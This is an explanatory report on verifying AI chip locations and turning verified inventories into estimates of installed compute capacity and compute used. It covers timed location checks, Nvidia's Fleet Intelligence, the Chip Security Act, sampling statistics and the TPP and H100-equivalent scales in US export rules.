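# From Verified Chip Locations to Compute Capacity and Compute Used

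## What a verified chip location shows and what it leaves out

Location verification checks that an identified chip is where its operator claims it is. The verifier may time a signal to the chip, send an inspector, or accept a sworn statement. Most of the interest comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of its fastest AI chips to China, smugglers get them there through third countries, and enforcement officials would like to notice when a chip goes missing. Location verification could also support the international agreements that researchers have proposed to limit how much computing goes into AI, since inspectors would first have to find the chips.

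A chip's verified location does not show what the chip is doing. A chip in a known building may be idle or running at full capacity on an undeclared job.

### Operations, speed and precision

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly, which is mostly multiplication and addition on very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the most familiar, and Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP (the name refers to the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). FLOP is an amount of work, like kilometres driven, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip performs per second.

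Precision, or bit length, is the number of bits a chip uses for each number, commonly 4, 8 or 16. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the chip can process more of them per second. An Nvidia H100, which many analysts use as their unit of comparison, peaks at roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A speed figure therefore means little without the precision. To account for this, US export rules use a single score, total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by bit length.

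### How a timed check works

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains the timed method in Transformer's 2025 news article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, runs a "landmark" server at a known address. The server sends the chip a message and starts a clock. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key embedded in the processor, which modern GPUs can use to attest to their identity. The server checks the signature and stops the clock.

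Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay puts a ceiling on the distance:

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here $t$ is the time between sending the message and receiving the reply, and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. We divide by two because the signal travels both ways. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, where there is also a landmark server. The southern coast of Hainan, in China, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a signal needs more than 12 milliseconds to get there and back. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, which rules out Hainan.

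Real signals are slower than this. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays loosen the bound but don't make it false. An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply. To make it look nearer, the operator would have to extract the signing key from the chip and answer from another machine.

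GPS is a poor substitute because, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, its signals often fail to get through data centre walls and can be faked.

The timed method is fairly cheap. IAPS estimates, according to Transformer, that it would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared timed signals with physical inspections, inventory software, mail-in inspections and video inspections, and favoured timed signals with inspectors to follow up leads. CSET expects the system to generate such leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that limit the net value. It recommends that a single body hold the record of where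 each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. Without that record, an enforcer would have nothing to compare a measured position with.

### What stays open after a good reply

A valid reply shows which device answered, when it answered, and the farthest away it could have been. That is enough for the purposes in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, where regulators would use locations to direct investigations and find stolen or missing chips, but it is weak evidence for anything else.

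Suppose a verifier monitors a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, 4,000 Nvidia H200s and 5,000 AMD MI325Xs for 30 days, and all 19,000 chips answer every ping. The verifier has not measured how fast the chips compute. It can look up the peak speed of each model, but it needs a trustworthy record linking chip identities to models to know which speed applies to which chip. The verifier also does not know how much the chips were used. A chip needs power to answer, but signing a reply takes little computation, and between pings the chip could have been off, idle or at full load. Over the 720 hours, the site could have logged anything from almost nothing to 13.68 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip active for one hour).

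The pings also don't show who is using the chips. A company can use computing power abroad without importing any components, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes. The US Commerce Department raised the same concern when it announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, it argued that without the rule, data centres in third countries could sell remote access to hardware that the export rules forbid selling directly.

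The verifier also doesn't learn what the chips computed. Supporters of timed checks see this as an advantage, because the check doesn't expose the customer's data and operators have less reason to resist it. But it is the main gap for anyone who wants to limit a particular kind of computing, such as training very large models.

A location check covers only chips that are already on a list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could name the owning company for 15.7 million of them. It could place only 15 percent in an identified facility, though it had looked only for large sites.

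### From a position to a total

Getting from located chips to an amount of computing takes several steps, and the verifier needs new information at each one.

| Quantity | What the verifier needs to get there |
|---|---|
| Chips located | Signed and timed replies, inspections or sworn statements |
| Chips counted by model | A record linking each identity to a model, with no chip missing or counted twice |
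| Installed capacity (FLOP/s) | The peak speed of each model, on a common scale |
| Chip-hours | The time each chip was active |
| Operations performed (FLOP) | The share of peak speed that the chips reached while active |
| Operations explained by declared work | The operator's list of jobs, and some way to check it |

The difference between the last two rows is unexplained computing. Compute accounting compares these rows, and it is the first step at which a verifier could say that a site did more computing than its operator admitted. Errors carry down the table, so a verifier who misses a tenth of the chips will probably also underestimate capacity, hours and operations by about a tenth.

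How far down the table a verifier has to go depends on the rule. For a cap on stock, such as a ceiling on the total speed of the AI chips a country may hold, the verifier can stop at installed capacity, because the cap applies whether or not the chips are running. Location checks and a sound inventory are most of what a verifier needs for this kind of rule, provided that few chips stay hidden.

A limit on cluster speed is also set in FLOP/s, but it applies to chips wired together so they can work on one job. Timed replies are weak evidence of whether chips are connected this way. Two chips that both reply from within 600 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur may share a rack or be in different cities, and someone has to inspect the building or the cabling to find out.

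Checking a limit on total training operations, measured in FLOP, requires everything in the table. Suppose a rule capped any one training run at $10^{25}$ operations. The invented site's 10,000 H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of about $10^{19}$ operations per second, so at full speed they would reach the cap in $10^{6}$ seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. At a quarter of that speed they would need about 46 days, which is longer than the 30-day watch, but the pings would look the same in both cases.

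Koopmanschap and Barten note that a threshold can limit either total operations or speed. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements whose measures they tabulate, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reporting of compute use. Since a registry cannot by itself show a breach of a limit on operations, a proposal with such a limit and no usage reporting has to rely on inspectors or on checks of the workloads themselves.

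### Location checks in December 2026

The main American bill on verifying chip locations is the Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill, and the details here come from that text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

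Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands within one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Four kinds qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips
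- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary finds convincing

A timed check is therefore one option among several, and the Secretary may vary the choice by region and by company. The Secretary may, but need not, keep a record of the location and current end-user of every exported chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, thinks this record should be compulsory because it would help to verify a later treaty. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips off the site first. That would matter a good deal for any count based on audits.

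The text also does not direct the Secretary to require anything that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a lock that stops a chip working outside a set area). It does not mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States. No provision requires operators to report how many hours their chips ran or how much they computed. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July of that year, shows earlier wording that came closer, with "workload verification methods" in a list of techniques for the Commerce Department to assess. The phrase is absent from the June 2026 text, though a catch-all about preventing "unauthorized use" would let the department look into such methods.

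The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee version of the bill, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimates that the work would require only ten more full-time staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and $12 million of spending through 2031.

By early December the bill's chances looked good. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The package is also set to include the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

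Industry had fought the tracking requirement. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

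On 30 November 2026 Nvidia moved on its own initiative to require some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Until then the software had been voluntary, except that cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software also records how busy the chips are.

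Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation over suspected diversion and denies wrongdoing. Huang had earlier said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's Nvidia GPUs. At the hearing, he said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but had stopped selling to it after inspections of some shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

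Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence, the starting point for the new requirement, covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's earlier worldwide count, which includes other makers' chips. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

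Coverage also depends on the chip model. TecnoAndroid lists cryptographic attestation in Fleet Intelligence for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets the monitoring software without attestation. Hopper hardware seems capable of more, since Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of timed location checks on H100s. But if the invented site belonged to a neocloud subject to Nvidia's requirement, its 14,000 Nvidia chips would report a location without a signed identity, and its 5,000 AMD chips would not report.

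## Turning located chips into an inventory by model

To estimate how much a site could compute, a verifier needs an inventory of its working chips by model. A country's inventory is the sum of its sites' inventories plus any chips held elsewhere. Each chip should have its own entry, because an inspector can't use a total such as "10,000 H100s" to select a particular chip and test it.

### What an entry contains

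A usable entry has six fields. A timed, signed reply fills in two of them.

| Field | Timed reply? | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Yes, if the chip signs | Serial number, read by software or by an inspector |
| Model | No | The maker's record linking identities to models |
| Memory | No | Data sheet, monitoring software, test |
| Interconnect (the links that carry data between chips) | No | Data sheet for the speed of the links, inspection for what they connect |
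| Firmware limits | No | Signed firmware measurements, test |
| Date last seen | Yes | Inspection log |

The inventory has to identify each chip's exact model. The H100 and the H20 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but the H20 is a heavily downgraded version made for China, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The H100 and H200 differ mainly in memory; the H100 has 80 gigabytes and the H200 has 141. Epoch AI counts these two together because Nvidia doesn't publish separate sales figures for them. Even an exact name can leave some doubt about speed, because Blackwell GPUs are rated 10 percent higher in systems that pair them with Nvidia's own processors than when sold alone.

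Firmware is the low-level software that controls the chip, and it can cap the chip's speed or its links. A data sheet gives the speed of the model as sold, so the verifier also needs to know whether the chip still runs the firmware it came with. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence checks this daily or on demand. A program on each machine collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with a certificate stored on the device. A remote Nvidia service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A verifier who relies on this check is trusting Nvidia, which makes the chip, supplies the reference values and runs the service.

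The H100 and H200 get no signed check in Fleet Intelligence, but the verifier can still collect unsigned readings from them. Elastic's *Nvidia GPU Monitoring* includes fields for the serial number, model name, firmware version and driver version. However, the operator controls the machine that reports these readings and could alter them before sending them.

The operator also supplies the site name. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page of the Fleet Intelligence documentation, whoever enrols a machine types in its "compute zone", and the machine appears as "Unassigned" if they leave it out. The zone is useful for sorting a list but isn't evidence of the machine's location.

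The verifier can use the date each chip was last seen to find stale entries. A chip that stops replying may have broken, or the operator may have unplugged, sold or smuggled it. The verifier needs a deadline after which someone goes to look for the chip. It also needs a way to test whether a chip works, since one with faulty memory may still sign a reply. Completing a short, prescribed calculation would be a reasonable test.

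### Confirming the claimed performance

The clearest official example of performance testing is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026 the bureau has reviewed applications to export chips up to roughly the level of the H200 and MI325X to China and Macau case by case, rather than presuming denial. The exporter must declare the chip's total processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power draw, and explain any change in these figures since the model's launch.

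An independent laboratory then has to confirm at least the first four figures before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. It may choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip.

The rule sets no sample size, although the strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on it. The laboratory also only has to confirm that the chips perform "at or below" the declared figures. That suits export control, where the concern is chips that are faster than declared. A slower chip passes, so a verifier who copied its declared speed into an inventory would overestimate the site's capacity.

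The test also happens only once, before export, so it can't catch later firmware changes. It applies only to these exports to China and Macau, so a data centre elsewhere could be full of chips that no outside laboratory has examined.

A verifier who distrusts the chip maker could buy a few chips of each model through ordinary dealers, so that the maker couldn't choose which ones it got, and measure their speed, memory and power draw for reference. It would then run the same tests on chips from the site. A large difference from the reference chips would suggest that the site's chip is a different model or that its firmware limits it.

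Testing the chips is slower and more intrusive than reading a data sheet, because the verifier has to remove chips from the site or run its own program on the operator's machines. Operators have commercial reasons to refuse both. Firmware could also slow a chip down during the test and restore its speed afterwards. Installing a known firmware version first would make that harder, but the verifier would have to get that version from someone it trusts.

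### How many chips to check

If every chip signs timed replies, the verifier can contact all of them and needs to sample only for checks that take more work, such as opening a server or running a performance test.

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the entries on a list are bad, meaning that the chip is missing or isn't what the entry describes. A chip picked at random is fine with probability $1 - f$, and $n$ independent picks are all fine with probability $(1 - f)^n$. The chance of finding at least one bad entry is therefore

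$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

| Chips checked | 0.1% bad | 1% bad | 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a fraction $f$ of the chips are the wrong model, the verifier has to check about $3/f$ chips at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. An export laboratory that tested 30 chips from a batch would probably find a wrong one if one in twenty were wrong, but if only one in a hundred were wrong, it would miss them all about three times out of four.

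Fleet size hardly affects these percentages, but it changes how many chips each one represents. One percent is 190 chips at the invented site, which has 19,000, and 20,000 chips in a country with two million. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled lots range from a handful of GPUs to shipments of 10,000. If 10,000 chips were missing from the invented site, the first few checks would almost certainly reveal it. If one eight-GPU server were missing, 300 checks would have only about a one in eight chance of finding the gap. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 7,100 checks by the formula, or about 5,900 if the inspector never draws the same chip twice.

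The formula overstates the chance of detection when the picks aren't independent. Suppose an inspector saves time by choosing 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each, 304 in total. If the operator has removed whole servers, the inspector has made only 38 independent picks, and the chance of noticing that one percent of the chips are gone drops from 95 percent to about 32 percent.

Imperfect tests have a similar effect. If a test recognises a misdescribed chip only half the time, $f$ in the formula has to be halved, and 300 tests of a fleet with one percent of its chips misdescribed have about a 78 percent chance of detecting at least one.

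The verifier must also choose the chips itself and reveal its choice late. An operator who learns a day ahead which chips the inspector wants to see could borrow replacements from another site.

### Chips missing from the list

Sampling can find errors only in existing entries, so it misses chips that nobody enrolled. In most places, these chips are probably the largest source of error in the inventory.

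Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million belong to a named company, and only about 3 million are in identified facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) split the 4.5 million not assigned to a named company into 1.12 million that belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million that belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

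These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100, rather than physical devices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's Chinese share, just over 5 percent, also fits 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. If so, the world stock probably contains fewer than 20.2 million physical chips, since many newer chips count as more than one H100.

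Fleet Intelligence's roughly 100,000 GPUs are half a percent of the world stock only if each is as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s. If every enrolled GPU were that fast, the share would be a little over one percent.

Counting physical devices gives a similar result. Epoch AI interprets Huang's figures to mean that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. The enrolled GPUs would be about 1.4 percent of that total, and a smaller share with later shipments included. So Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to place more than ten times as much capacity in known buildings as Nvidia's software covers. Enrolment also doesn't guarantee that Nvidia knows where a GPU is. When Tom's Hardware reported on the software in 2026, before Nvidia made it compulsory for some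 neoclouds, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using it.

Some of the gap comes from chips made by companies other than Nvidia. Google's own TPUs account for almost 4 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the world total, and Epoch AI also tracks chips from Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. A verifier who enrolled only Nvidia hardware would miss the invented site's 5,000 AMD MI325Xs, 26 percent of its devices. Epoch AI's Nvidia count and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis both exclude gaming GPUs, although some AI developers use them.

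An unpowered chip in storage can't answer a ping, but a cap on stock would have to include it because its owner could soon plug it in. Sales data don't show when chips start running, because makers usually record revenue when they deliver to the first customer, often a company that assembles servers. According to Epoch AI, the chips may then take weeks or months to start running in a data centre. Epoch AI's headline figures leave out unsold stock at Nvidia and other makers, so neither pings nor sales data would reveal a warehouse of unsold chips.

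Epoch AI's Chinese total also excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers sent more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. The makers had sold those chips, so the world total presumably still includes them under another owner. Smuggling can therefore make a country's inventory wrong without affecting the world total.

Whole sites can also go unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely because of their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of rooftop or ground-mounted chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also think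 an operator who is trying to hide could conceal 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

Counting a chip twice inflates the inventory. Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so Epoch AI halves it. Rented chips can also be counted twice, because the cloud company that owns them and the developer that uses them may both declare them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Its median estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and adding them to the owners' totals would count all of that capacity twice. Tying each inventory entry to one device identity makes such duplicates easy to spot, because both declarations lead to the same entry.

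A verifier can compare its list with sales only roughly. Epoch AI estimates shipments by dividing Nvidia's revenue for each model by an assumed average price. For Blackwell, this gives about 2.5 million GPUs through October 2025, some 15 percent below the 3 million implied by Huang's figure. With errors of that size, a verifier could use sales data to detect that a country had left out a third of its chips, but probably not a tenth.

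### The invented site's inventory

Suppose the invented site belongs to a cloud company that has enrolled in Fleet Intelligence. An inspector visits, reads the serial number of every chip and finds no spares in the storeroom. The inspector then picks 300 chips at random, with each model sampled in proportion to its share of the total, and tests them against reference parts. All 300 are present and match their descriptions.

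| Model | Chips listed | Chips tested | Source of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 158 | Unsigned software reading, checked by inspector |
| Nvidia H200 | 4,000 | 63 | Unsigned software reading, checked by inspector |
| AMD MI325X | 5,000 | 79 | Inspector only |
| Total | 19,000 | 300 | |

With 95 percent confidence, no more than about 190 of the 19,000 entries are bad. The percentage limit for each model is higher because fewer tests support it. After 63 clean tests of H200s, up to 4.6 percent of that model could still be missing or misdescribed, which is also about 190 chips.

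## Putting different chips on one scale

The invented site's inventory lists 19,000 chips, but that is not an amount of computing, because an MI325X can do about a third more operations per second than an H100. To get installed capacity, the verifier gives each model a weight that reflects its peak speed, multiplies the weight by the number of chips and adds up the results:

$$C = \sum_i n_i\,w_i$$

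Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of model $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that model. US export law bases its weights on total processing performance (TPP), while many analysts use H100-equivalents (H100e). The two scales agree on every model at the invented site but differ by half on Nvidia's B300, a recent chip with very fast 4-bit arithmetic.

### Total processing performance

US export rules sort goods by classification code, and the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Its technical notes define the score as

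$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

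Multiplying by the bit length offsets the speed a chip gains from using shorter numbers. A chip can often do twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, because the same circuits can handle two 8-bit numbers instead of one 16-bit number. Its TPP is then the same at both bit lengths.

If a chip's scores differ across bit lengths, the highest one counts. The exporter must also use the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure, but only for dense matrices. Makers often quote a second, higher speed "with sparsity", because some chips can skip some of the many zeros in an AI model's matrices. For Nvidia's chips, this speed has usually been double the dense speed.

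The H100's score takes three steps:

1. Nvidia's data sheet gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. Half of that, 989.5 trillion, is the dense speed.
2. Multiplying by 16 bits gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.
3. The dense 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832, so the H100's TPP is 15,832.

The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 and therefore the same score. AMD gives the MI325X a dense peak of about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2,615 trillion at 8 bits, and either figure gives a TPP of about 20,900.

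These figures are for the fastest version of the H100, which Nvidia sells on modules for eight-GPU servers. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card that peaks at about 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 12,100. If an inventory lists this card only as "H100", someone who assumes it is the faster version could overstate its speed by almost a third.

Mistaking a sparse speed for a dense one is even easier. Notebookcheck describes an Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia B200s that delivers $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ 4-bit operations per second. That is about 18,000 trillion per chip, twice the B200's dense speed. A verifier who used this figure would calculate a TPP of about 73,000 per chip instead of the correct 36,000.

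### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips:

$$\text{H100e} = n \times \frac{\text{peak dense 8-bit operations per second}}{1{,}979 \times 10^{12}}$$

An MI325X counts as 2,615 / 1,979, or about 1.32, H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as about 0.66 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

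Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a number of H100s is easier to picture than $10^{20}$ operations per second. It chose 8-bit precision because it understands that companies now commonly run models at that precision and that the major AI labs also train at it. It acknowledges that using another precision, or TPP, can change the ratio between two chips, but argues that the choice usually doesn't matter because speed usually doubles when the bit length halves. For chips that follow this pattern, the H100e weight is TPP divided by 15,832.

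Other counts use other precisions, and are converted using the H100's speed at the same precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures speed at 16 bits, and projects that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will reach $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations per second with two million chips. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second gives about 20 million H100e, or ten per chip. Dividing by 1,979 trillion instead would wrongly halve the answer.

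China's national target is harder to convert. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the government aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaFLOPS ($3 \times 10^{20}$ 32-bit operations per second) in 2025. If speed fell in proportion to bit length, an H100 would do about 495 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and the target would equal about 600,000 H100s. But the H100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at only 67 trillion operations per second, because Nvidia designed most of its circuits for shorter numbers. At that speed, the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. The two answers differ by a factor of seven, and a verifier would need to know which chips make up the total to choose between them.

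### Where the two scales part

Nvidia rates the version of the B300 that it pairs with its own processors at 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. Halving the bit length triples the speed instead of doubling it. The 8-bit score is 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 and the 4-bit score is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. TPP is the higher of the two, so a B300 counts as 3.79 H100s. Epoch AI's definition doesn't include the 4-bit speed, so under it a B300 counts as 2.53 H100s.

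| Chip | Format with the highest score | TPP | TPP relative to an H100 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 16-bit or 8-bit | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI325X | 16-bit or 8-bit | about 20,900 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Nvidia B300 (paired version) | 4-bit | 60,000 | 3.79 | 2.53 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 16-bit, or 8-bit integer | about 12,000 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8-bit | about 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

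The gap already affects published estimates. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China can make between 60,000 and 160,000 "Blackwell-equivalents" a year, or between 227,400 and 606,400 "Hopper-equivalents". The Hopper figures are 3.79 times the Blackwell figures, so the estimate evidently weights chips by TPP and uses the 4-bit speed of Blackwell (the generation that includes the B300). A reader who converted the Blackwell figures with Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53 would get 152,000 to 405,000 Hopper chips and underestimate Chinese output by a third.

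A legal limit would have the same problem. Suppose a rule caps the invented site at 30,000 H100-equivalents without defining that unit, and the operator replaces its 5,000 MI325Xs with 5,000 B300s. The site would comply if H100-equivalents were calculated from 8-bit performance, which gives about 26,600, but would be in breach if they were calculated from TPP, which gives about 32,900.

The weight given to Huawei's chips depends on whether integer arithmetic should count. The Ascend 910C does about 752 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second. It does about 1,504 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but only on integers (whole numbers), because it has no native 8-bit floating-point format. Integers work well for running a finished model converted to them, but they are awkward for training. Epoch AI's definition and TPP both count either kind of 8-bit number, so the 910C gets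 a weight of 0.76 on both scales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the same 76 percent from Huawei's own figures. For a job that needs 8-bit floating-point numbers, the 910C would have to use 16 bits at half the speed, and would be worth only 0.38 of an H100.

That could reverse the order of two Huawei chips. The newer Ascend 950DT does have an 8-bit floating-point format. Huawei plans a 524-exaFLOPS cluster (at 8 bits) of these chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025), and Notebookcheck puts the number of chips at 524,288. That is about 1,000 trillion operations per second per chip, or 0.51 H100e. The older 910C leads on both standard scales, 0.76 to 0.51, but the 950DT leads for 8-bit floating-point work, 0.51 to 0.38.

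TPP's highest-score rule suits export control because the drafters want to cover any chip that is fast in any format. For a limit on training, a fixed 8-bit scale is probably closer to what the chips would do, though it overrates chips like the 910C. The verifier can record each model's dense speed at 4, 8 and 16 bits in the inventory, note which formats are integers, and then calculate whatever total the rule requires.

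### Sums and counts in export law

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a buyer in an eligible country may receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year without the seller needing a licence. That allowance covers 1,699 H100s, 1,285 MI325Xs or 448 B300s. If the bureau had defined the same allowance in 8-bit H100e, it would cover 672 B300s.

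The allowance belongs to the ultimate parent company, so a firm can't multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries or from several sellers. Only chips at or above the main control threshold count towards it, which for most chips means a TPP of at least 4,800. The tally relies heavily on the buyer, which must certify that it hasn't used up its allowance and notify the bureau when it has. Exporters must give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Since the allowance resets each January, a buyer could receive two years' worth, nearly 3,400 H100s, in the few weeks around the new year.

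The exception came from the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule also allotted each country outside the closest US allies and the embargoed states 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. The bureau's online copy of the exception, last updated in February 2025, still presents it as current, but an exporter couldn't safely rely on it.

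Both limits counted deliveries. A chip that broke or left the country would still have counted against the allocation, and one that arrived before 2025 would not have counted. An inventory counts the chips currently in place, so a verifier would also need delivery dates to check limits like these.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used TPP differently in its January 2026 rule on exports to China and Macau. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is about 80 points under the TPP limit, while the B300's score is nearly three times the limit.

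The rule also limits the number of chips. Its preamble describes a ceiling on shipments to China and Macau of 50 percent of the units of the same product that the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The binding text applies the 50 percent to aggregate TPP, again for the same products. For a single model the two versions are equivalent, because the weight $w$ appears on both sides and cancels:

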